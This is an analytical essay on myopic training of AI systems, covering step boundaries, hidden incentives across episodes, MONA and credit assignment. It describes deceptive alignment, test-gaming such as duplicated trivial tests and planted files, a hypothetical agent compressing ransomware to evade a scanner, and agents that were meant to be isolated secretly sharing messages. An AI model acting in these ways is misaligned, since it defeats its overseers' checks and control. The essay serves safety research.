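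The adversary's reward for a step is roughly the distance its argument moves the estimate. In an invented example, the estimated probability that a claim is true starts at 0.5. Presenting all the evidence at once would move it to 0.9 and earn 0.4. Half the evidence is misleading by itself. Presenting that half first would move the estimate to 0.2 and earn 0.3, and presenting the rest would then move it to 0.9 and earn 0.7. An adversary that maximizes only its reward for the current step presents everything at once, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. One that maximizes its total reward over the exchange presents the misleading half first and earns 1.0.

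Hubinger's proposal needs *per-step myopia*, where a model cares only about its reward for the current step. Debate needs only *per-episode myopia*, so a debater may plan across its whole debate but must not care about the next one. A debater that wanted reward across all debates could become deceptively aligned and behave well in training to get itself deployed.

In the 2022 discussion of the steering test, Murphy defended the token as the unit because he expected per-step myopia to be easier to enforce. An inspector would only have to detect multi-step optimisation, not find out whether it crosses the episode boundary. A reader thought that crossing an episode boundary was the clearer fault, because designers intend each completion to be independent of the others, given the prompt and the training data. Murphy agreed that a way to verify per-episode myopia would be very interesting. He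 had listed a test across several episodes as a future experiment, though he would have been very surprised by a positive result from GPT-3 models.

Hubinger's argument is much weaker if a step is long. An adversary that writes a 2,000-token argument in one step will probably plan within it, and its per-step reward encourages this. An inspector who looks inside the network will find optimisation over many tokens and will have to work out whether it stops at the end of the argument. The same difficulty, working out how far the optimisation extends, made per-episode myopia hard to verify.

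### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

A behavioural test checks whether a model will accept a small loss now for a gain after the episode boundary, without looking inside the network. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two such tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, with content recommendation in mind. A system that predicts which articles users will click can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They named the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, because the algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. The incentive to cause this shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

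In the main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In the game used by Krueger and colleagues, defecting always earns 1/2 more on the current move, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward for the next move. With a discount factor of zero per move, the agent should learn to defect, and they count cooperation as failure. They call each move a time step. Carlsmith uses a similar game, in which an agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent, but he calls each day an episode.

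A short calculation shows why the result depends on the training scheme. If the agent cooperates with probability $p$, its long-run average reward is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 1)$$

The first $p$ is the benefit from previous cooperation, and $-\tfrac{1}{2}p$ is the reward given up by cooperating now. A myopic gradient update treats the previous move as fixed, so only the second term affects it, and it lowers $p$. A procedure that compares whole policies by their reward includes both terms and favours a higher $p$.

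As the calculation predicts, agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method almost always learned to defect. Carlsmith had wondered whether an agent that starts in a good episode might get more reward than expected and so reinforce whatever policy had led there. In this game, the extra reward reinforces whichever move the agent makes next. The agent can't see its previous move, so on average the extra reward favours neither cooperating nor defecting.

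#### What made agents cooperate

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every $T$ moves, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the discount factor of zero stayed the same. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Across populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements produced more cooperation.

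Cooperation appeared even at $T = 1$, when selection is based on a single move and so has no longer a horizon than the agents do. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation through a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on its last move, which tends to make its current reward higher. In a population of cooperators, who earn 0 each, an agent that switches to defection earns 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on, so its advantage lasts only one move.

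Control experiments separated the two explanations. In one, the outer loop adjusted the agents to maximise their summed reward over the last $T$ moves. Cooperation then appeared only when $T$ was above 1, as expected if a longer horizon produces cooperation.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. This version keeps a running average of the reward for each action and takes the action with the higher average, except that it moves at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, and in several of those it cooperated on 80 to 90% of moves. In the cooperative runs, the averages for both actions stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, the average was about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting.

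This happens because the agent usually repeats its last move. Once it starts defecting, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −1/2, which lowers the average reward for defecting. The failure lasted through runs of 50,000 moves, but it required a contrived start, in which the agent began in the favourable state with an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. So the Q-learning result proves that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often such agents behave non-myopically.

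#### A remedy that worked only in the simple games

In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if its second guess exceeds 0.5, the first number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Guessing that high adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next one, so it can reduce the total error if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training often failed it.

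Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner collects the benefit of any sacrifice. In both tests this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with 10 learners and $T = 1$ the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also eliminated the Q-learning failures.

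In a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, the recommender's choices changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the audience faster and users' interests more. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60%, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this setting, because the copies of the environment drift apart and no longer call for the same behaviour.

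All of these environments are tiny, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number. This simplicity makes the causes clear, but the failure rates can't be carried over to larger systems.

### Giving the test to a language model

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the three, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on language models but reports no results. Adapting the original test is difficult because it evaluates learning algorithms, which start from scratch, while a pre-trained model already has dispositions and needs to find out what the goal is.

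A tester could state the goal in a prompt, but cooperation would then be hard to interpret and might depend on the wording. The alternative is to fine-tune the model in the game with myopic reinforcement learning. If the model still cooperated, the author would treat this as fairly strong evidence that it was malign, and would advise extreme caution even in further tests. However, the 2020 paper is probably in the model's training data, and the game is so simple that the model might recognise the test and defect on purpose.

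A language model might also cooperate because it is simulating a far-sighted person, which one commenter considered a central obstacle. One suggestion was to run the test in a setting very different from anything in the training data, perhaps in an invented language.

Another, more speculative reason to expect cooperation comes from functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) argues that a model that absorbed this idea from its training text might cooperate with its own future copies, even though its training objective covered only the next token. For example, it might sacrifice accuracy on one example to make later ones more predictable. But gradient descent selects against any such sacrifice that lowers the current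 reward, according to *Non-myopia stories*. This selection stops once the model is deployed and no longer gets updates.

### How separate episodes become linked

Training can reward an action's effect on a later episode only if the action can influence that episode and the outcome then feeds back into the choice of weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learner's actions could influence later episodes, but the outcomes did not feed back in this way.

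An outer loop that selects among agents can give feedback over a longer span than gradient updates do. *Non-myopia stories* describes a setup in which gradient descent updates 100 stamp collectors every 10 days, and every 50 days the code copies the 50 best over the 50 worst. A collector that gives up stamps early to get more later loses reward in the first updates but may win the 50-day comparison. It can also be hard to tell from the training code how long a span the training rewards. Carlsmith describes a scheme in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of the strategy game StarCraft, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent could throw an earlier game to improve its chances in the last one, the scheme would put some pressure on it to do so, even though gradient descent treats each game separately.

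Developers also run outer loops informally when they try several training set-ups and keep the best. Carlsmith thinks this pressure is generally weak enough to ignore next to gradient descent. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates provides at most about ten bits of information, which supports his view, though a few bits could still matter if some candidates already had the trait.

Persistent memory lets one episode influence later ones. Suppose a coding agent can save notes that the agent on the next task will read. If each task has its own reward and its own update, training reinforces reading useful notes but gives no credit for writing them. If developers keep the notes of agents that score well and delete the others, they create an outer loop that selects text instead of weights, and notes that help later episodes tend to survive. The choice of training data can also link episodes. *Non-myopia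 stories* mentions a language model whose performance determines which documents it sees next, so it could do badly at first to get easier ones later.

Shared files and message boards link episodes that run at the same time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. These were evaluation runs, but Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, notes that OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned boards in training since May.

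If each training run has its own score, an agent that reads a useful message on a shared board gets credit for the result, and the agent that posted it gets none. Per-episode credit should therefore teach agents to use the board but not to make sacrifices for it. The July agents did make sacrifices, and the published findings don't establish why. The tendency could have come from pre-training on human cooperation, from training runs that were themselves linked, or from each agent expecting the group's results to help with its own task.

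### How much work fits into one episode

Even if nothing links the episodes, per-episode myopia allows any plan that pays off before the episode ends. METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much work such a plan could include. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating success to human time. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least two working days for a person.

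That figure is a lower bound at the edge of what METR could measure, and METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. When METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took people eight hours or longer. In March, it reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

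METR published its newest results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as growing quickly and getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

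A time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in a few hours. The horizon also doesn't show how long developers' training episodes are. But if a developer trains an agent on tasks of this size and rewards only the result, training has to assign credit across the entire task. METR also requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, whereas a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. An agent has to carry information and plans across such a task, and training with per-episode myopia rewards it for doing so.

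Carlsmith considers month-long episodes. An agent that wanted only the reward for its current episode would then have an incentive to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process, provided the attempt brought it more reward within the month. He also suspects, without much confidence, that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences. But training still wouldn't pressure the model to care about anything after the month, and would penalise it for giving up reward within the month for a later benefit.

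Training needs many episodes, so they can't be arbitrarily long. A developer who wants an agent to maximise a company's profit over a year can't wait a year for each reward. One option is to reward short-term behaviour that looks likely to produce the profit. This brings back Ngo's worry that rewards based on forecasts can teach a model to pursue distant results. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are a noisier signal than outcomes. A supervisor may correctly judge that an agent's behaviour will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others along the way.

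## Can a step be defined so that myopia has a fixed meaning?

An agent that learns to imitate a human could first give the human a simple plan, which would make the human easier to imitate. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent with a time discount of zero would never do this. That holds if giving the plan and imitating its execution are separate steps. If one step covers both, the simple plan raises the score for that step, and training favours it even with a discount of zero. To prevent this, a developer has to put a step boundary between the plan and its execution, ideally for a reason other than convenience.

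### Any task as a single choice

Game theory has a standard way to merge many steps into one. Before a game starts, a player can choose a plan that specifies a move for every situation that could arise. The *normal form* of the game lists all such plans and their payoffs. In this form, choosing a plan is the player's only decision, however many moves the game has.

The same trick works for an agent and its environment. Suppose an agent responds twice, can choose between two responses each time, and gets either "yes" or "no" from the environment in between. A complete plan specifies the first response, the second response after "yes" and the second response after "no", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. Each plan $\sigma$ has an expected total reward

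$$U(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t \;\Big|\; \sigma\Big]$$

where $T$ is the number of turns. The sum on the right can be as far-sighted as one likes. But $U(\sigma)$ is one reward for one action with nothing after it, so the choice of a plan fits the definition of myopic training.

The usual training update fits this description too. A model that picks each response as it goes is in effect picking a plan at random, with probability

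$$P_\theta(\sigma) = \prod_{h} \pi_\theta(\sigma(h) \mid h)$$

where $h$ runs over all the situations the plan covers. The gradient of $\log P_\theta(\sigma)$ includes terms for situations that never arose. The reward doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in them, so those terms average to zero, and with no discounting the ordinary far-sighted update is left. For a single response and its tokens, the two descriptions gave the same update for every sample. For whole plans, they agree on average.

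If credit crosses episodes, as it can in population-based training, one can treat the entire training run as the step. No update can depend on anything after the run, so every finite run is myopic for some choice of step. Choosing smaller steps can make training non-myopic. Any response can be split into tokens, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can be split further into 17 yes-or-no choices. A reward for that token credits the first choice for the results of the other sixteen.

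Calling training "myopic" without specifying a grouping, meaning a division of the agent's output into consecutive blocks, excludes nothing. Training is *myopic relative to a grouping* if no action gets credit for a reward that belongs to a later block. Merging blocks preserves this property, but splitting them can break it. MONA's training on tests and code is myopic relative to responses and far-sighted relative to tokens, and anyone with the training code can check both statements.

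### What a reply changes

The best answer to this argument is that a plan whose later steps depend on what the agent observes differs in kind from a fixed string of text. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in either of two drawers. The agent opens the left drawer, looks inside, and must then say where the key is. The plan "say left if the key is there, otherwise say right" always succeeds, whereas a fixed text written in advance succeeds half the time. More planning can't improve the fixed text, because the agent has to write its answer before it sees what is in the drawer.

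No outside information arrives while a model is writing a response. Everything it reads is either in the prompt or its own output, so choosing the response token by token is equivalent to choosing it all at once. The task determines where outside information arrives, but how developers divide up a response is only a convention.

The number of possible plans also grows much faster than the number of possible texts. With two possible responses per turn and two possible replies, a five-turn plan has to cover 31 situations, so there are $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, such plans. An overseer who wanted to approve a plan as a single action would have to read its response to all 31 situations. When a developer calls a five-turn episode one action, the overseer in practice scores the five responses that happened and never sees the rest of the plan.

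The normal form also assumes that the player who chooses the plan will carry it out. Short-sighted training removes this assumption because, according to Farquhar and colleagues, the agent at one moment is indifferent to the results of the same agent later. A reader of their announcement compared this to economic models in which each generation maximises its own utility. Such a generation can foresee that the next one will undo its policies, and may want to prevent this without caring about the next generation's welfare. The person who replied hoped there would be little such conflict, since the overseer is supposed to encourage long-term plans, but thought it could arise if the overseer was bad enough. So if credit stops at a boundary, the complete plan no longer belongs to a single player.

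I think this answer shows that replies are real boundaries, so not all boundaries are arbitrary. But a developer may still have good reasons to want the credit to end somewhere else.

### Five places to put the boundary

The table gives the size of one step under each of five possible boundaries, for cases from the earlier sections. The last column assumes a model that writes 100 tokens per second, or 6,000 per minute.

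| Case | Ends at a reward or reply | Largest unit an overseer can judge | Too small for serious harm | Span that training credits | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token pre-training | Token | Token | Whole text | Token for outputs, whole text for hidden states | Doesn't apply |
| Maths answer with one final check | Response | Response, if only the answer matters | Response | Response | A quarter of a 23,000-token response |
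| Tests, then code | Response | Less than the program, unless the tests are good | Both responses | One response under MONA, both under ordinary training | Possibly both responses |
| Twelve tool calls in one trace | Each of 13 stretches of text | Depends on the tools | Depends on the agent's permissions | Whatever the code sets | Part of one call, or all twelve |
| Runs that share a message board | Text between two messages read | Possibly more than one run | Depends on what the group can reach | One run, unless the runs are linked | Parts of many runs |

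No two columns agree in every row. They agree most on the maths answer, which involves no outside replies and has no effects on the world, and least on the agents, where the choice of step matters most.

#### Rewards and replies

Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that a step ends at "a reward or a response from the environment which the policy could condition on". The wording leaves open whether the policy must be able to see the reward. When developers score each line of a worked solution, the policy doesn't see the scores. If only rewards the policy can see end a step, the whole solution is one step. If any reward does, each line is a step, and developers can add steps by adding scores.

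Replies have a different weakness because an agent can get one at any time. Suppose a model is halfway through a proof and asks a calculator for 7 × 8. By the footnote's definition, the proof now has two steps. If credit ends at each step, the definitions in the first half get no credit for the conclusion in the second, although the calculator contributed nothing.

One could repair this by counting only replies that carry information, but that would miss actions with large effects and predictable replies. A reply the agent can predict with certainty carries 0 bits, a yes-or-no reply it can predict with 99% confidence carries about 0.08, and a coin flip carries 1. At 0 bits the plan no longer branches, so it is equivalent to a text, and the argument from the two drawers gives no reason for a boundary. But a command that deletes a company's database also returns a predictable "done", and an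 overseer would want a boundary there more than anywhere else.

#### What an overseer can judge, and what can do harm

Farquhar and colleagues recommend two other standards for choosing a step. Because MONA does not prevent hacks within a step, they advise designers to shrink the step until they can evaluate it accurately. The step should also be safely smaller than one in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. For a weak agent, that might still allow a long step. For a strongly superhuman one, they expect this limit to constrain the step strongly, though they are uncertain by how much. They think most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one HTTP call (a single request from a program to a web server).

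Judgeable steps have a lower limit as well as an upper one. An overseer can't rate half a number, and can say little about a mouse movement without knowing what it is for. If $L$ is the length of a step, the two pieces of advice together require

$$L_{\text{min}} \le L \le \min(L_{\text{max}},\, L_{\text{harm}})$$

where $L_{\text{min}}$ and $L_{\text{max}}$ are the shortest and longest steps the overseer can judge, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the longest step that can't do serious harm. Nothing guarantees that such an $L$ exists. One HTTP call can transfer money or delete a database, and an overseer may need to see several calls to understand what the agent is doing. The developer then has to take permissions away from the agent, because no choice of step size will help.

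Harm doesn't grow steadily with length, either. A ten-token command can do far more damage than a 65,000-token proof. In a hypothetical case from the MONA paper, an agent trained to make a profit discovers ransomware and compresses the malicious code to evade a scanner. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, because it doesn't look more useful to the overseer. This works if compressing the code and collecting the money are separate steps. If the agent writes one script that compresses the code, sends it and collects the ransom, the whole scheme is a single step, and the reward for profit can reinforce all of it.

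The step size that each standard allows also changes, because a better-informed overseer can judge longer steps and a more capable agent can do more damage in short ones. A developer who uses these standards to set the step size can't expect "myopic" to mean the same thing for next year's model.

#### Credited span and clock time

The span that training credits, which Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, doesn't depend on what the developer calls a step. But it is useless as a definition of a step, because every training method is myopic relative to the span it credits. The span also differs between actions. If training gives full credit across ten turns, the span is ten turns for the first turn and one for the last.

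It works better as a measurement, although Carlsmith warns that the measurement is hard to make. He thinks a close look at the training process should in theory reveal many, if not all, of the incentives, and that experiments are important too. One commenter thought the concept was confused and suggested that some of what Carlsmith treats as impossible by definition might only be rare.

Clock time is an attractive unit because everybody agrees on what a minute is. Carlsmith uses it for his examples, and the end of a training run sets a firm outer limit. It also suits the voice assistant, whose responses depend on where the speech recogniser happens to cut the audio.

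Defining a step by clock time doesn't fix the meaning of myopia, because a faster computer fits more planning into the same minute. Clock time could also favour hacks. Ten copies of a trivial test followed by `return A` take a few hundred tokens, so at 100 tokens per second both responses finish within a minute, and the trivial tests get credit for the program's reward. A thorough set of tests and a real solution may take longer than a minute, in which case the tests get no credit for the solution's reward. Steps can also be empty, since an agent that sends an email and waits three days for an answer does nothing for thousands of consecutive one-minute steps.

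### Ten tokens or a thousand

The most concrete discussion of step size is in the comments on the announcement of MONA. A reader asked what MONA would look like for a general-purpose agent that uses a computer. He imagined a training run of 10 trillion tokens, divided into a trillion basic actions. For each action, three models would spend 10,000 tokens debating whether it was good. He worried that the agent would learn actions that looked good to these models without being useful.

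Shah answered that an overseer's mistakes needn't ruin the agent. When booking a table at a restaurant, the agent might click on "Menu" by mistake and the overseer might approve. The overseer can see the history, so it should then approve going back and clicking on "Book". The agent would be inefficient but would still book the table. In an edit, Shah added that he wasn't sure how large the reader's actions were. If they were about ten tokens, enough to click a button, he would recommend much larger steps, each with perhaps 100 such actions.

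He gave no calculation for this figure, but the amount of text the judges must write is a good argument for it. In the reader's version, the judges write 1,000 tokens for every token the agent writes. With 100 actions per step and the same debate for each step, they write 10 tokens per agent token.

However, a hundred clicks usually bring up many new pages, and the agent can condition on each of them. By the definition in the MONA footnote, Shah's larger step is therefore up to a hundred steps. In the team's auction study, the myopic agents likewise learned from an entire auction at a time. In practice, the developers choose a block of activity and stop the credit at the end of it, regardless of any replies the agent receives inside the block.

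The larger step also fits badly with the exception Shah suggested in the same comment, under which the overseer sees the immediate result of each action. If one action is a hundred clicks, its immediate result is probably the finished booking.

### Are short steps easier to judge?

The case for small steps depends on a claim that nobody in this literature has tested directly. Farquhar and colleagues list it as an assumption of their approach. They mention that a single step offers fewer tricks to choose from, and that a long plan can lead to states unlike any that humans have experienced. Lindner added in Filan's interview that people in such states may rely more on the numerical reward and less on their own understanding.

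The footnote's narrower hypothesis is that a sequence of steps is harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length because the sequence branches at each reply. This hypothesis is about replies, so it implies nothing about whether 100 tokens are easier to judge than 1,000. Lindner compares one step with ten steps of the same size, so the ten steps also contain ten times as much activity. If a developer instead divides a fixed amount of activity into smaller steps, the agent can still do everything it could do before.

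The work on maths problems gives some support, since Uesato and colleagues' results suggested that a correct step is easier to recognise than a correct answer. But a step in mathematics is usually right or wrong when it is written, which often isn't true of a click or a line in an email.

People disagree about single steps even in grade-school mathematics. In one experiment by Uesato and colleagues, when one rater found a reasoning mistake in a solution with a correct answer, the other rater agreed only about one time in eleven.

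Judging a short step can also take a lot of reading. In the discussion of computer-using agents, another commenter proposed showing a human rater a problem, an intended solution, the trace so far and two possible next steps. The job gets harder as the trace grows, and the commenter thought it would be impossible at trillions of tokens without help from AI debaters. The commenter imagined a debater objecting that a step merely rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, which nobody could tell from reading only the step. If a judge rereads everything so far before each score, a 20,000-token trace in 100-token steps requires about 2 million tokens of reading.

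Smaller steps can also produce more mistakes in total. Suppose a judge is wrong about 20% of 2,000-token steps and 2% of 100-token steps. Over a 20,000-token trace, the judge makes two mistakes on average with long steps and four with short ones, although its error rate per step is ten times lower with short steps. The mistakes are smaller, and Shah's restaurant example shows why some of them are easy to undo, but a deleted file or a sent email is not.

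The same commenter suggested that the rater should prefer steps that are easy to understand, regardless of length, and mark down a leap that reaches the right conclusion by a route the rater can't follow. Training an agent this way would give it a reason to produce steps the rater can judge, but also steps that merely seem easy to follow.

The coding experiment shows that a rater's instructions can matter more than the size of the step. The rating prompt gives a test case 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, then averages the points over the whole set. Ten copies of one correct test would therefore earn full marks, as Filan suspected. A separate reward for the number of tests falls by 0.1 for each test above or below ten, so ten copies lose nothing there either. The step was short and the rater could read all of it, but a rater that followed its instructions exactly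 would have found nothing wrong.

A better test would plant known hacks in recorded agent runs, cut the runs into pieces of different lengths, and measure how many hacks overseers find for the same amount of reading. It would have to vary piece length and the number of outside replies separately, because the arguments for short steps don't distinguish between them.

### Counting acts

A reward for ten tests or a penalty per act requires a way to count tests or acts. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to count acts. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts one action with four descriptions. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman counts different acts because their properties differ. Flipping the switch caused the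 light to go on, but it would be odd to say that turning on the light caused the light to go on. On his view, the man does one act by doing another.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a penalty of 1 for each harmful act, and the agent deletes 500 files with one command. Davidson's way of counting gives a penalty of 1, since the agent did one thing. Goldman's allows a separate act for each file, and so a penalty of at least 500. An agent trained with the lower count has a reason to do as much harm as possible with each command.

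A developer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because a penalty can be based on something other than steps. A penalty per deleted file is the same whether the agent deletes the files with one command or 500. MONA's coding experiment penalised programs per character, which leaves no room for disagreement about the count. False claims, the invented example in the opening section, are harder to count. If an assistant writes that someone owns three houses in Spain, and the person owns none, it isn't obvious how many false claims that is.

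### Listing what earns credit

The same move is available for myopia. A developer can stop counting steps and state which later events earn credit for an action. MONA's theorem already has this form, since it names the states and rewards that an agent has an incentive to control. In general, let $r_j$ be the reward at point $j$, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that training gives it when crediting action $i$:

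$$C_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, r_j$$

For three responses with a reward each, and no discounting, the weights under MONA, under a horizon of two responses and under ordinary training are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the weight matrix, each row corresponds to a response and each column to a reward. Splitting a response into tokens gives each token a copy of that response's row, so the weights don't depend on how a step is defined.

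A table of weights also gives more information than a grouping of responses into blocks. With a horizon of two, the first response gets credit for the second reward, so those two responses must be in the same block. The second response gets credit for the third reward, so the third response must be in that block too. The same reasoning applies to each later response, so the smallest block that makes this training myopic is the whole episode, as it is for ordinary training. The grouping is therefore the same in both cases, but the table of weights also shows that the first response gets no credit for the third reward when the horizon is two.

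Listing also works for the agent that plants a file on its third tool call and reads it on the ninth to pass a check. Whether the run contains one response or thirteen, a reviewer only has to ask if the result of the check counts towards the credit for the third call.

The weights alone aren't enough, because a reward can contain information about later events. When the MONA team let a frozen model finish each loan application and used the result as approval, the weights were still those of the first matrix. A complete list therefore also has to record what the grader had seen when setting each reward. It has to include channels the developers didn't build, such as a message board that agents find by themselves, but it can include only those that somebody knows about.

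Predictions are harder to list. Under Carlsmith's rule, a supervisor's perfect prediction of an outcome and the outcome itself would be separate entries, although training on either produces the same updates. He admits that accurate predictions are one way short episodes could produce a model that optimises for the long term. A list that includes a prediction should therefore also state what is being predicted.
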